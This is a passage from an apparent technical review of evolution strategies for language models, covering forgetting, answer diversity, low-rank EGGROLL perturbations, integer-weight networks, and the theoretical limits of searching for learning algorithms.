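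The random part did little damage because it spread over so many weights. After 100 steps, the model was a distance of 87 from its starting point, which is about 0.0014 per weight across four billion weights. The program made slightly larger changes, of 0.0015 per weight, to create each test copy, and those copies still worked.

Hoy and colleagues also blended the final ES and GRPO models by averaging their weights in different proportions. The blends performed about as well as the originals, so both models lie in one connected region of good solutions. Qiyao Liang and others found that the reward curves noticeably in only a few directions during fine-tuning. Whitelam's theory of genetic algorithms also relies on curvature being uneven across directions.

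Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, found that larger models need smaller populations, so the number of weights does not explain how large a population is needed. The right population also depends on the reward. Cho and Han, in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, note that training can succeed with a population of one when the reward is a smooth measure of error, but often needs about 30 when each answer is marked right or wrong. Right-or-wrong scoring often gives two perturbed models the same total, and equal totals don't show which direction is better.

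### Random sampling around pretrained weights

If useful changes are that easy to find, a step-by-step search may be unnecessary. Yulu Gan and Phillip Isola tested this in *Neural Thickets* (2026). They added random perturbations to a pretrained model's weights, kept the versions that did best on a task, and chose each answer by a vote among them. They used only one generation and made no updates. The method was competitive with PPO, GRPO and ES on large current models.

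Gan and Isola found that the method depends on the model's size and pretraining. Slight changes to a small model's weights so rarely make it better at a given task that finding the ones that do takes a structured method such as gradient descent. Improvements are common among slight changes to a large, well-pretrained model, and different changes help with different tasks.

Uber's random search on Atari had also found good solutions near its starting weights. Those weights were random, so the solutions were nearby because of the type of network and perhaps because the games were easy, whereas in language models they are nearby because of pretraining. Voting also gives Gan and Isola's method an advantage over a single fine-tuned model, but it requires running several models for each question.

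### The dispute over forgetting

Changes to the weights that make no difference to Countdown may still damage other abilities. Abdi and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights on Countdown and regularly tested it on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a sentence. With ES, Countdown scores levelled off after about 200 steps, but HellaSwag scores kept falling, to about 10% below their best. HellaSwag scores stayed stable with GRPO.

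After 500 steps, ES had moved the weights about 1,000 times as far as GRPO had. GRPO left around 95% of the weights almost unchanged, whereas ES changed nearly all of them. Abdi and colleagues conclude that these large, widespread changes caused the forgetting, though they tested only one earlier skill and one population size, 30.

Hoy and colleagues measured a roughly 100-fold gap in distance and found a more mixed pattern. After training on all four tasks, the ES model had fallen from 77.5% to 73.8% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, while the GRPO model had risen to 78.3%. On a test of following instructions, ES gained 2.2 points and GRPO lost 1.3. Running ES for 300 steps per task instead of 100 made the model much worse at the earlier tasks, so the researchers recommend stopping early.

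In May 2026, Qiu's group replied with *Overcoming Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning with Evolution Strategies* (Schweighofer, Hayes and colleagues, 2026), which describes the loss of earlier skills as drift that can reverse. In one run, HellaSwag accuracy fell by 8 points over 300 steps and later returned to its original level. GRPO also caused forgetting when the new task was logical reasoning. Across all the models and tasks compared, the median change in earlier skills was −2.5 points for ES and +0.3 for GRPO.

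The formula for random movement predicts less drift with larger populations, and Schweighofer and colleagues also found less forgetting when populations were larger. The figures below are averages over three runs.

| Population | Change on Countdown | Average change on six other tests |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | +45.3 points | −5.2 points |
| 128 | +48.6 points | −0.6 points |
| 256 | +48.4 points | +0.3 points |

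They also propose a remedy that needs less compute, anchored weight decay, which keeps pulling the weights back towards their starting values. It protected earlier skills about as well as a large population did, without reducing the gains on the new task.

Ba and colleagues, who are not part of Qiu's group, attribute the forgetting to overfitting instead. Most studies that reported forgetting had trained on about 200 examples, and a model trained hundreds of times on the same few questions may adapt to them and lose other abilities. They found that with suitable training settings, ES largely preserved other abilities even though it changed the weights substantially. Nearly all the improvement on the new task came from the small share of weights that had changed most. Park and colleagues found the same in their self-knowledge experiments.

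Overfitting is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Schweighofer and colleagues used the same 200 examples for every population size, and the average loss disappeared with the largest one. But Ba and colleagues' results show that a large distance is not enough to cause forgetting. Most likely, random drift puts earlier skills at risk, and the damage depends on the population size, the length of training and the data. If so, forgetting seems to be a problem that ES users can control, usually with more computation, rather than a reason to rule the method out.

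### One answer or many

People often use a language model by asking for many answers and keeping one that passes a check, such as a proof that a computer can verify. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ answers is correct. Suppose that model A always solves the first of two problems and never solves the second, while model B solves them 60% and 20% of the time. With one answer each, A scores 50% and B scores 40%. With ten answers, A still scores 50%, but B scores

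$$\frac{(1 - 0.4^{10}) + (1 - 0.8^{10})}{2} \approx 95\%.$$

Reinforcement learning tends to make language models rely on a few approaches. It raises the probability of answers that have already earned a reward, so a model loses other approaches that occasionally worked. With enough attempts, the original model can even outperform the fine-tuned one.

*Beyond the Best Guess* (Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026), another study from Qiu's group, found that ES mostly avoids this problem. The team trained models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. On grade-school maths problems, ES usually overtook reinforcement learning once models were allowed about two answers per question, and it never fell below the original model in their tests.

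They also counted which problems one maths model could solve before and after training. Across three sets of problems, the model gained 84 and lost 24 with ES, compared with 52 gained and 106 lost with reinforcement learning. On more than a quarter of the problems lost with reinforcement learning, the model gave nearly the same wrong answer every time. ES also did better when the model answered each problem many times and its most common answer counted as final, a method that is useful when nobody can check each answer. However, for this model and the larger ones, ES was compared with published models that other groups had trained, so the conditions were not identical.

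Ba and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with their own GRPO runs, using about as much computation as ES. GRPO improved single answers more on average, while ES did better with 16 or 32 answers. After training on grade-school maths, GRPO did worse than the original model at both 16 and 32 answers in 15 of 18 comparisons. Running one method after the other combined some of their advantages.

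Ba and colleagues attribute the difference to the variety among the perturbed models. If one model solves a problem 90% of the time and another solves it 10% of the time, the chance that at least one succeeds is $1 - 0.1 \times 0.9 = 91\%$. Two attempts by a model that succeeds half the time give only 75%. But ES merges its perturbed models into one at every step, and the proof that the merged model keeps this benefit holds only under certain conditions, so the experiments are better evidence than the theory.

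### What pretraining had already supplied

In each Countdown run, ES received 30 scores per step for 500 steps, or 15,000 scores. Those scores and their random seeds are enough to rebuild the fine-tuned model from the original. At four bytes per number, the scores and seeds take up 120 kilobytes, while the model's three billion weights take up about six gigabytes at two bytes each. The random seeds contain no information about the task, so everything the search learned from Countdown came from the scores. Gradient descent had already produced the model's ability to read the question, do arithmetic and write out its reasoning.

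A population of 30 therefore works for large models when most directions in weight space hardly affect the task and better versions of the model are common nearby, but not in general. Gan and Isola found that the second condition fails for small models. Good pretraining seems to create both conditions. The experiments show that evolutionary methods can adjust billions of weights, contrary to earlier belief, but they provide little evidence about whether such methods could find the weights of a capable language model from scratch.

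As in 2017, ES is only loosely evolutionary. But it replaces gradient descent in the last stage of training, where it uses less memory and produces a wider range of correct answers. A developer could use it for those reasons alone and still pretrain with backpropagation.

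## EGGROLL: populations of a million and training without backpropagation

Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned language models with only 30 perturbed copies per step. Training a model from random weights seems to need far more, and large populations run slowly on ordinary hardware. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) introduced EGGROLL, a form of ES that can test over a million perturbations per update on a single GPU. The team used it to fine-tune models with up to 14 billion weights and to train a very small language model from scratch. Later work suggests that backpropagation is still far more efficient for training from scratch.

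### Why separate perturbations slow down a GPU

A GPU does arithmetic much faster than it fetches numbers from memory. Each second, NVIDIA's H100 can do about 1,000 trillion operations but move only 3.35 trillion bytes, so it needs to do about 300 operations per byte to use its full arithmetic speed. Language models normally reach this ratio by processing many inputs together, so that the GPU fetches a layer's weights once and applies them to the whole batch. For a layer with 8,192 inputs and 8,192 outputs, a batch of 324 is enough.

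ES loses this advantage if every candidate has its own perturbation of every weight. The GPU then has to fetch a separate matrix for each candidate, and it uses each number in that matrix only once. It does less than one operation per byte fetched, however large the population, so more than 99% of its arithmetic capacity is unused.

Earlier programs, including the one by Qiu and colleagues, avoided the problem by having each perturbed model answer many questions. This keeps the GPU busy, but it uses the computation to score a few perturbations precisely instead of trying many different ones.

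### Perturbations made from two thin matrices

For a weight matrix $W$ with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, EGGROLL draws two thin random matrices, $A$ with $m$ rows and $B$ with $n$ rows. Each has only $r$ columns. The program perturbs the weights by $\sigma E$, where

$$E = \frac{1}{\sqrt{r}}AB^\top.$$

The number $r$ is the rank of the perturbation and is often 1, which makes $A$ and $B$ single columns. If $A$ contains 1 and 2, and $B$ contains 3 and −1, then

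$$E = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & -1 \\ 6 & -2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, a full perturbation contains 16,777,216 random numbers. A rank-one perturbation needs only 4,096 + 4,096 = 8,192, or 2,048 times fewer.

The program also never has to build $E$. For an input $x$, the perturbed layer computes

$$(W + \sigma E)x = Wx + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{r}}A(B^\top x).$$

If both inputs in the small example are 1, then $B^\top x = 3 - 1 = 2$, and multiplying $A$ by 2 gives 2 and 4, the same result as multiplying $x$ by $E$. All the candidates share $W$, so the GPU can compute $Wx$ for the whole population in one batch. In a speed test on layers of width 8,192, EGGROLL reached up to 91% of the speed of ordinary batch processing, which was roughly a hundred times the speed of ES with full perturbations.

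A rank-one perturbation is very restricted. In the example, the second row of $E$ has to be a multiple of the first. But the update is a weighted sum of many perturbations, and the sum can escape this restriction:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Neither row of the result is a multiple of the other, so the result has rank two. With $N$ perturbations, the rank of the update can be as high as the smallest of $Nr$, $m$ and $n$, so 4,096 rank-one perturbations are enough for a full-rank update to the 4,096-wide layer. LoRA, by contrast, trains the thin matrices themselves, which limits the rank of the total change to the model. In 2025, Jack Garbus and Jordan Pollack used thin matrices as an indirect encoding for evolved networks, and their method has the same limit however large the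 population is.

### Reinforcement learning and mathematics

Sarkar and colleagues compared EGGROLL with OpenAI's version of ES in 16 reinforcement learning environments, including simulated robots and puzzles. Both methods trained networks with three layers of 256 units. The researchers chose each method's settings from 20 trial runs per environment. EGGROLL did better in seven environments, about equally well in seven and worse in two. Thin perturbations therefore don't seem to hurt performance much, at least for networks of this size.

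For fine-tuning, they mostly used RWKV-7, a family of recurrent language models. Unlike a Transformer's, an RWKV model's memory use does not grow with the length of the text, which leaves room for more candidates. After eight hours on one GPU, EGGROLL raised a model with 1.5 billion weights to 35% on Countdown, while GRPO reached 23%. EGGROLL also did better than GRPO on grade-school maths, using a model with seven billion weights on eight GPUs and generating 8,192 answers at a time, compared with GRPO's 256.

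EGGROLL and reinforcement learning tied on a Transformer. The table shows the percentage of problems that Qwen3-4B-Base solved before and after training on maths questions. The reinforcement learning scores come from an earlier study whose main settings Sarkar and colleagues copied.

| Test | Before | Reinforcement learning | EGGROLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 50.2 | 67.4 | 75.8 |
| OlympiadBench | 24.4 | 33.5 | 37.3 |
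| AIME 2024 | 10.0 | 16.7 | 13.3 |
| AMC | 33.7 | 49.4 | 49.4 |
| MinervaMath | 21.7 | 40.1 | 31.3 |
| Average | 28.0 | 41.4 | 41.4 |

The largest model they fine-tuned was an RWKV-7 with 14 billion weights, which took 12 hours on 32 GPUs. Its score rose from 13% to 30% on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, from 7% to 33% on the 2025 AIME, and from 11% to 13% on HMMT 2025, another competition. They chose the best saved version of the model by its 2024 AIME score, so the 2025 result is better evidence, although each year's AIME has only 30 problems. They did not compare EGGROLL with GRPO at this size because GRPO needed too much memory. The experiment shows that EGGROLL can fine-tune a model when there is too little memory for standard reinforcement learning, but not which method would produce the better model on larger hardware.

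Sarkar and colleagues also trained a smaller Qwen model to get at least one of four answers right (pass@4), and its answers became more varied during training. When they used EGGROLL to improve single answers instead, the model increasingly repeated the same answer. Hayes and colleagues had found that ES mostly avoids this loss of variety, so the outcome may depend on the objective and settings as well as on the use of ES.

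### When ES follows the gradient

ES follows the ordinary gradient when its perturbations are small enough, and Sarkar and colleagues worked out how small they must be in very large networks. If a perturbation changes each of a network's $d$ weights by about $\sigma$, the perturbed network is about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$ away from the unperturbed one. With a fixed $\sigma$, this distance grows with the size of the network.

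Let $F(\theta)$ be the score at the centre and $\eta(\theta)$ the average score of the cloud. They proved that if $\sigma$ shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt{d}$, then

$$\lVert\nabla\eta(\theta) - \nabla F(\theta)\rVert \to 0 \quad \text{as } d \to \infty.$$

The perturbed networks then stay so close to the centre that the score changes almost linearly between them. The theorem requires the score to be smooth in a small region around the centre but allows sudden jumps elsewhere. The gradient must also stay bounded as the network grows, and the score must not rise too steeply far from the centre.

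An artificial score shows why the rate matters:

$$F(\theta) = \theta_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\theta_1\left(\theta_2^2 + \ldots + \theta_d^2\right).$$

When all the weights are zero, the gradient for $\theta_1$ is 1. The average ES update for $\theta_1$, before scaling by the step size, is $1 - \sigma^2(d-1)/2$.

| Size of perturbations | Update with 10,000 weights | Update with 1,000,000 weights |
|---|---|---|
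| $\sigma = 1/d$ | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| $\sigma = 1/\sqrt{d}$ | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| $\sigma = 0.01$ | 0.50 | −49 |

In the first row, ES agrees with the gradient. In the second, it differs from the gradient, and the difference remains as the network grows. In the third, it eventually moves the weight the opposite way, because that improves the average score of a very wide cloud.

Sarkar and colleagues proved a similar result for rank-one perturbations under stricter conditions. The theorems describe a trend as networks grow, so they can't show whether $\sigma$ is small enough in a particular network. For example, they can't show whether a $\sigma$ of 0.001 was small enough in Qiu and colleagues' models with three billion weights, where each perturbation had a length of about 55.

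Direct measurements suggest that the average update can be close to the gradient. In *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, Kaya and Hashemi (2026) perturbed blocks of 256 weights in a Qwen model and averaged the results over 8,192 directions. The average had a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the gradient from backpropagation, where 1 would mean the same direction.

In this regime, ES approximates gradient descent but takes more compute. On average it follows the same local gradient, so it should also get stuck in many of the same local optima. Its successes then show that a noisy estimate of the gradient is enough to train a network. Finding solutions that gradient descent would miss would be much stronger support for evolved AI.

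ES still has the advantage that it needs only a score, so it can train systems that backpropagation cannot handle directly, such as networks whose weights are whole numbers and systems that combine a network with a separate program for memory or calculation. In one experiment, Sarkar and colleagues rounded the main weights of a seven-billion-weight RWKV model to whole numbers, which left it unable to solve any of the test's maths problems. They then used EGGROLL to adjust the rounded weights directly until the model could solve some of the problems again.

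### A peak that rank-one updates leave

Kaya and Hashemi found that low-rank perturbations can also cause an error that a larger population won't remove. Their example has a 2 × 2 weight matrix and a score built from cosine waves, with a peak where all the weights are zero. The average score of the perturbed networks also peaks there. Yet the average rank-one update pushes the weights away from the peak along one direction, while rank-two updates bring them back.

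The average update can tilt away from the true slope because the perturbations don't match the update formula. The formula assumes that every entry of the perturbation is an independent draw from a normal distribution, which makes all directions equally likely. The product of two thin random matrices does not have this property.

The example uses $\sigma = 1$, which is large compared with the width of the waves. For any quadratic score, the average update equals the exact gradient, whatever the rank $r$ and $\sigma$. For other smooth scores, the main error from low rank is proportional to $\sigma^2/r$, so it should be tiny at the usual fine-tuning value of $\sigma = 0.001$. In Kaya and Hashemi's language model runs, raising the rank from one to eight had no consistent benefit and made the runs take 12–25% longer. Raising $\sigma$ to 0.004 lowered the average reward by 70–100%.

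### Sampling error and LOO-ROLL

Even when the average update is correct, a finite population gives only a noisy estimate of it. Suppose that the score is a straight slope near the centre, $g$ is its true gradient and $\hat{g}$ is the estimate from $N$ mirrored pairs. Kaya and Hashemi showed that for one weight matrix,

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert\hat{g} - g\rVert^2}{\lVert g\rVert^2} = \frac{1}{N}\left(mn + 1 + \frac{2(m + n + 1)}{r}\right).$$

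The term $mn$ is the number of weights. For the 4,096-wide layer, the value inside the brackets is 16,777,217 with full perturbations, and rank-one perturbations add 16,386, or about 0.1%. EGGROLL therefore loses almost no accuracy, but it does not reduce the main source of error, the $mn$ term. With a population of 1,048,576, which forms 524,288 pairs, the squared error for this layer alone is still 32 times the squared length of the gradient.

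Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré (2026) point out in *Scaling Zero-Order Pretraining through Model Sharding* that a model with ten times as many weights needs ten times as many perturbations for an equally accurate update, and that each perturbation takes about ten times as much computation to test. The update therefore takes about a hundred times as much computation, whereas backpropagation takes only about ten times as much.

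Fine-tuning can work with small populations, probably because only a few directions in parameter space matter. One fine-tuning run with a population of two failed until Cho and Han stopped standardizing the rewards.

Kaya and Hashemi also proposed a more efficient estimate called LOO-ROLL ("leave one out"). Mirrored pairs use two evaluations to measure one direction, while LOO-ROLL evaluates each direction once and compares its score with the average of all the other candidates. If three candidates score 3, 5 and 10, the first is 4.5 below the average of the other two, the second is 1.5 below and the third is 6 above. Because every evaluation tests a new direction, LOO-ROLL has about half the squared error of mirrored pairs for the same number of evaluations.

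The table shows accuracy on grade-school maths (GSM8K) and harder competition problems (MATH-500). The two middle columns show results when both methods ran for the same length of time. The last column shows LOO-ROLL's lead when both used the same number of evaluations.

| Model and test | EGGROLL, equal time | LOO-ROLL, equal time | LOO-ROLL's lead, equal evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion weights, GSM8K | 38.1% | 63.0% | −4.8 points |
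| Qwen3, 8 billion, GSM8K | 65.9% | 80.0% | −1.1 points |
| Qwen3, 14 billion, GSM8K | 71.2% | 79.1% | −0.1 points |
| Qwen3, 14 billion, MATH-500 | 44.7% | 52.8% | +0.6 points |

Given equal time, LOO-ROLL did significantly better than EGGROLL in 11 of 14 combinations of model and task, and significantly worse in none. Nearly all of the benefit came from making more updates. On MATH-500 with the 14-billion-weight model, LOO-ROLL made about 523 updates in 29 hours, while EGGROLL made 200. Using the saved evaluations to make each update more accurate instead brought almost no benefit. In fine-tuning, many rough updates may therefore be more useful than fewer accurate ones. However, the EGGROLL runs were short, and a longer run that had stopped improving would probably benefit less from extra updates.

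### A language model made of whole numbers

In their most unusual experiment, Sarkar and colleagues trained a recurrent network called EGG from scratch to predict the next character in MiniPile, a small collection of text. The network has six layers of width 256, which by their formula gives about 4.86 million weights. Every weight is a whole number from −127 to 127, and the program calculates only with whole numbers.

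EGG also has no activation functions. Networks normally need them because a series of linear layers can only compute a linear function. EGG is nonlinear because its numbers have a limited range, so 100 + 100 gives 127, the maximum. Backpropagation cannot train EGG directly, because a very small change to a weight either has no effect or is not a whole number. Researchers who train low-precision networks with backpropagation usually get around this by keeping some decimal numbers in the calculation.

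For each mirrored pair, the program records only which candidate predicted the text better. It adds up the perturbations accordingly and moves each weight up or down by one if its total passes a threshold. The candidates process 100 characters between updates and keep their memory of earlier text.

The researchers measured performance in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of text using the model's predictions. Guessing evenly among the 256 possible bytes would take 8 bits. With a population of 1,048,576, EGG reached 3.40, which means it gave the correct byte a geometric average probability of about 9.5%. A Transformer of the same width and depth, trained with backpropagation on the same amount of text per step, reached 3.58, or about 8.4%.

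This experiment shows that ES can train, from random weights, a kind of language model that ordinary backpropagation cannot. It does not show that ES is a better way to train language models. The largest EGG run took about 180 times as many GPU-hours as the Transformer. The two models also had different architectures, and the Transformer was trained with plain SGD, although developers normally use more sophisticated versions of gradient descent such as Adam.

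A population of two did much worse than larger populations trained on the same text. The largest populations needed more text per update to be useful. With only four passages per update, a population of 1,048,576 did hardly better than one of 262,144. Sarkar and colleagues found that a population needs roughly one passage for every 4,096 candidates to perform near its best. By that rule, the largest run needed 256 passages per update, but the main experiment used 16.

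### Splitting a model into independent experts

Because the sampling error grows with the number of weights perturbed together, Chaubard and colleagues tried perturbing fewer at once. Their method, SOMA, divides a language model into separate recurrent networks called experts. Each expert trains on its own cluster of similar documents and is scored separately. The model then averages the predictions of up to four experts whose clusters best match the text.

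If a model has two experts and a single combined score, a change in the score could come from perturbing either expert, so each adds noise to the other's estimate. Scoring the experts separately removes this noise. With $N$ experts of equal size, this should cut the relative squared error to about $1/N$. In a test with four experts, the error fell by a factor of 4.02. But with separate scores, the experts cannot learn anything from each other's text.

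Chaubard and colleagues trained the recurrent layers using random perturbations in mirrored pairs, much as in ES. They trained the output layer with an exact local gradient instead. They compared models with about 8.4 million weights after roughly 150 GPU-hours of training on web text. The table gives the results in bits per byte, where lower is better.

| Model | Updates | Test result |
|---|---|---|
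| SOMA with two experts, 64 pairs per update | 65,000 per expert | 2.54 |
| One network, 64 pairs | 30,000 | 2.89 |
| One network, 256 pairs | 1,320 | 3.04 |
| One network, 1,024 pairs | 839 | 2.89 |
| EGGROLL, population of 1,048,576 | 7,400 | 3.19 |

More perturbations made each update of the single network more accurate but left time for far fewer updates, so the final result did not improve. At this budget, splitting the model into two experts worked better than splitting it into eight or 256. The EGGROLL network was the researchers' own version, with ordinary decimal weights and a different recurrent design, so the training method may not fully explain why it came last. Its score is also not comparable with EGG's 3.40, which was measured on different text.

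Backpropagation did much better than any of these methods. On a separate validation set, a single recurrent network of similar size trained by backpropagation reached 1.47 bits per byte after 50 GPU-hours. SOMA with two experts reached 2.79 after the same number of GPU-hours. With 256 experts, it reached only 2.47 after about 41,900 GPU-hours, more than 800 times as much computation. Differences in hardware and training settings are unlikely to explain so large a gap.

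In *Scaling Recurrent Neural Networks to a Billion Parameters with Zero-Order Optimization*, Chaubard and Kochenderfer (2025) had reported that random perturbations could train recurrent networks as fast as backpropagation or up to 19 times faster, with far less memory. The 2026 comparison shows that this advantage does not extend to predicting ordinary text, at least with the methods tested.

Chaubard and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which Nathan Allaire and others used a similar method, with perturbations built from smaller matrices, to pretrain a larger model, OpenAI's early language model GPT-2 Small. The study used different text and a different measure of performance, so its results do not show whether the approach narrows the gap with backpropagation.

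## Search spaces that contain every learning algorithm, and the cost of searching them

In nearly all the experiments so far, people chose the learning algorithm or used none, and evolution adjusted a network's weights or structure. Clune wants an AI-GA to find its own learning algorithm, so its search space must contain good ones, including some that nobody has thought of. He relies on two theorems about what neural networks can represent, but neither shows that a search would find a good learning algorithm. The main evidence that a search could find one is that natural evolution produced brains.

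### Learning as a function

A learning algorithm takes past data $D$ and a new input $x^*$ and returns an output:

$$\hat{y} = g(D, x^*).$$

A simple learning algorithm finds the past input most similar to $x^*$ and returns its label. Backpropagation also fits the definition if $g$ covers both the training run and the trained network's answer.

Suppose that inputs and labels are single bits and that there is only one past example. There are then $2^3 = 8$ possible combinations of the example and the new input. A learning algorithm has to answer 0 or 1 for each combination, so there are $2^8 = 256$ possible algorithms, including one that ignores the data and always answers 0. With three past examples and four-bit inputs, there are $2^{19} = 524{,}288$ combinations and $2^{524{,}288}$ algorithms. A search space that contains every learning algorithm must include all of these, and nearly all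 of them are useless.

### Recurrent networks with fixed weights

A recurrent network can learn without changing its weights because its activity carries over from one step to the next. Take a single unit that estimates the local temperature from a series of readings $x_t$:

$$h_t = 0.9h_{t-1} + 0.1x_t.$$

If the unit starts at 0 and every reading is 20, its estimate is 13.0 after ten readings and 19.9 after fifty. If the readings then drop to 5, the estimate falls to about 10 after ten more. The weights 0.9 and 0.1 determine how the unit learns, and $h_t$ stores what it has learned. In a larger network, an outer search can choose the weights so that the network's activity follows a much more complicated learning rule. Clune reports that, on simple reinforcement learning tasks, networks trained this way have learned to balance exploring against using what they know. Some of that work used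 policy gradients for the outer search.

Siegelmann and Sontag (1992) proved in *On the Computational Power of Neural Nets* that recurrent networks can simulate any Turing machine. A Turing machine is an idealized computer with unlimited memory, and it can run any program that an ordinary computer can. Recurrent networks can therefore carry out any learning algorithm that can be written as a program.

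The network needs somewhere to keep an unlimited amount of data, and a single unit's activity is enough if its precision is unlimited. One method writes each bit as a digit in base 4, with 3 for a one and 1 for a zero. The string 101 becomes

$$q = \frac{3}{4} + \frac{1}{16} + \frac{3}{64} \approx 0.859.$$

The network reads the first bit by computing $4q - 2$ and clipping the result to the range from 0 to 1. Here the result is 1.4375, which clips to 1. It then removes that bit by computing $4q - 3 = 0.4375$, which is the code for the remaining string, 01. Ordinary units can do this because it takes only multiplication by fixed weights, addition and clipping.

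Each stored bit uses two binary digits of precision. A standard 32-bit number has 24 such digits, so on a real computer the unit could store only about 12 bits. The theorem is still relevant, because real computers also have limited memory and still run useful programs. But a real network needs more units to store more, and the theorem sets no limit on how long the simulated program takes to finish.

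Siegelmann and Sontag also showed that about 1,000 units are enough for a universal network, which can run any program. Such a network has at most a million connections, fewer than Uber's Atari networks. But someone has to supply the program in its input, and having a universal network doesn't make it any easier to find a program for general intelligence.

### Gradient descent from a chosen starting point

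The other theorem Clune cites concerns Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning (MAML), in which the outer search chooses only the starting weights for gradient descent. *Meta-Learning and Universality* (Finn and Levine, 2017) proved that MAML is in principle as expressive as a recurrent network, even though its learning rule is always the same. With the right starting weights, a deep enough network can approximate any continuous function of one training example and a new input after a single gradient step, as long as the values stay within a bounded range.

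Their theorem has several conditions:

- **Depth.** With one example, a gradient step can change each weight matrix only by a rank-one matrix, the restricted kind that EGGROLL uses for its perturbations. Multiplying many layers together gets around this limit.
- **Order.** With several examples, the result covers only learning algorithms that ignore the order of the data. The temperature unit above would not qualify, because it gives recent readings more weight.
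- **Error function.** The gradient must reveal the correct label. If the network first predicts 0 and the label is $y$, the gradient of the squared error is $-2y$, which identifies $y$. The gradient of the absolute error is −1 for every positive label, so 3 and 300 look the same.
- **Extra inputs.** The network needs at least one additional input whose value also changes in the gradient step. Otherwise, the construction could not treat the training input and the new input differently.

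The proof builds something like a lookup table. It divides the possible inputs into small cells and uses roughly one layer for each pairing of a training input with a new input. If an input consists of ten numbers and the table distinguishes ten values of each, there are $10^{10}$ possible inputs and $10^{20}$ pairs. Finn and Levine call the proof simple but inefficient and expect that a much more efficient one exists. Their construction works even when the gradient points in the wrong direction, because it uses the gradient only to carry the label back into the network. The proof therefore shows what a network could represent but doesn't explain how useful learning by gradient descent normally works.

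Their experiments show that two methods can behave differently even if both can represent the same learning algorithms in theory. They compared MAML with two learners that take in the training data directly, on recognizing handwritten characters and fitting sine curves. All three did about equally well on tasks like those used in training. When the characters were stretched or the curves had larger amplitudes, MAML did better. Clune gives a similar example from his own group, in which recurrent networks whose connections strengthen with use outperformed LSTMs, a standard type of recurrent network, on some problems that require remembering a lot. The fact that a search space contains every learning algorithm is therefore little help in predicting which ones a search will find.

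### Counting the candidates

Suppose that a program consists of 20 instructions and that there are 1,000 options for each. There are then

$$1{,}000^{20} = 10^{60}$$

possible programs. A billion computers that each tested a billion programs per second would need $10^{42}$ seconds to try them all, or about $2 \times 10^{24}$ times the age of the universe. It would not help much if many programs worked. If one in $10^{50}$ did, there would be ten billion solutions, but a random search would still need about $10^{50}$ tests to find one.

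Evolution can build on partial success, so it does not have to try every program. How much this helps depends on how many instructions have to be right together before the score improves. The table assumes that the search can get one group of instructions right at a time and then keep it fixed.

| Instructions that must be right together | Groups | Most tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20,000 |
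| 2 | 10 | 10 million |
| 5 | 4 | $4 \times 10^{15}$ |
| 20 | 1 | $10^{60}$ |

All four rows have the same search space and could have the same solution. Evolution's chances of finding it depend on whether a path of small improvements leads there, and we can't infer this from the size of the space. Similarly, ES could fine-tune billions of weights because many small changes to a pretrained language model improve its score.

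### Levin's universal search

One method will find a solution even without such a path, provided that a program can produce one and a computer can check it. Levin recalls in *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat’s Theorem* that he included this method in a paper he submitted in 1972. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) explains that the search runs all programs in parallel and gives a program of $l$ bits a share $2^{-l}$ of the computing time. If the programs are 0, 10, 110 and 111, their shares are a half, a quarter, an eighth and an eighth. The search checks each answer a program produces and stops at the first correct one.

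If a program $p$ of length $l(p)$ solves the problem, the total time is at most

$$2^{l(p)} \times (\text{time to run } p + \text{time to check its answer}).$$

Finding a 10-bit program that takes 1,000 steps to run and check requires about a million steps. For a 100-bit program, the search multiplies the time to run and check it by $2^{100}$, or about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$. Even if running and checking took only a microsecond, the search could last $4 \times 10^{16}$ years, about three million times the age of the universe. Specifying 20 instructions, each chosen from 1,000 options, takes about 199 bits, which makes the factor $10^{60}$.

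Theorists nonetheless call Levin search optimal, because it is slower than any other algorithm, even one not yet discovered, by at most a factor that depends on the algorithm and not on the size of the problem. Hutter reduced this factor to 5 by also searching through proofs that programs are correct and fast. But his method adds a huge fixed amount of computing time, which roughly doubles with each additional bit in the length of the proof.

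Both methods require a precise definition of success. Hutter notes that Levin search does not apply to reinforcement learning, and that his own method does not help with poorly specified problems. General intelligence is hard to define, and nobody can test for it in the microsecond that the example assumes. A test that took a day would multiply the search time by 86 billion.

Levin suspects that the constant factors need not be enormous. He argues that human brains evolved for jumping around in trees, yet people prove difficult theorems, so the brain must contain an efficient and fairly universal method of guessing. He admits that this is just a feeling, and no one yet knows whether any search algorithm comes within a factor of ten of the best possible speed.

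Prior knowledge could also explain human success. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) proves that if learning from past data makes a solution $\Delta$ bits shorter to describe, universal search finds it $2^{\Delta}$ times faster. Knowledge that shortened a 100-bit solution to 20 bits would reduce the factor from $10^{30}$ to about a million. People get such knowledge from their genes, their own experience and other people. An evolutionary search that starts from random programs has only the knowledge that its designers build into the instructions and the scoring.

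### Environments that can be anything

The same difficulty arises when an algorithm generates training environments, the third pillar of Clune's plan. POET, for example, could produce only obstacle courses. Clune calls a way of describing environments "Darwin Complete" if it can produce every possible learning environment, by analogy with computers that can run every program. His group's candidate is the Generative Teaching Network, a neural network that produces training data for another network. Since recurrent networks can compute anything a Turing machine can, a recurrent version could in theory generate virtual worlds with sound, touch and smell.

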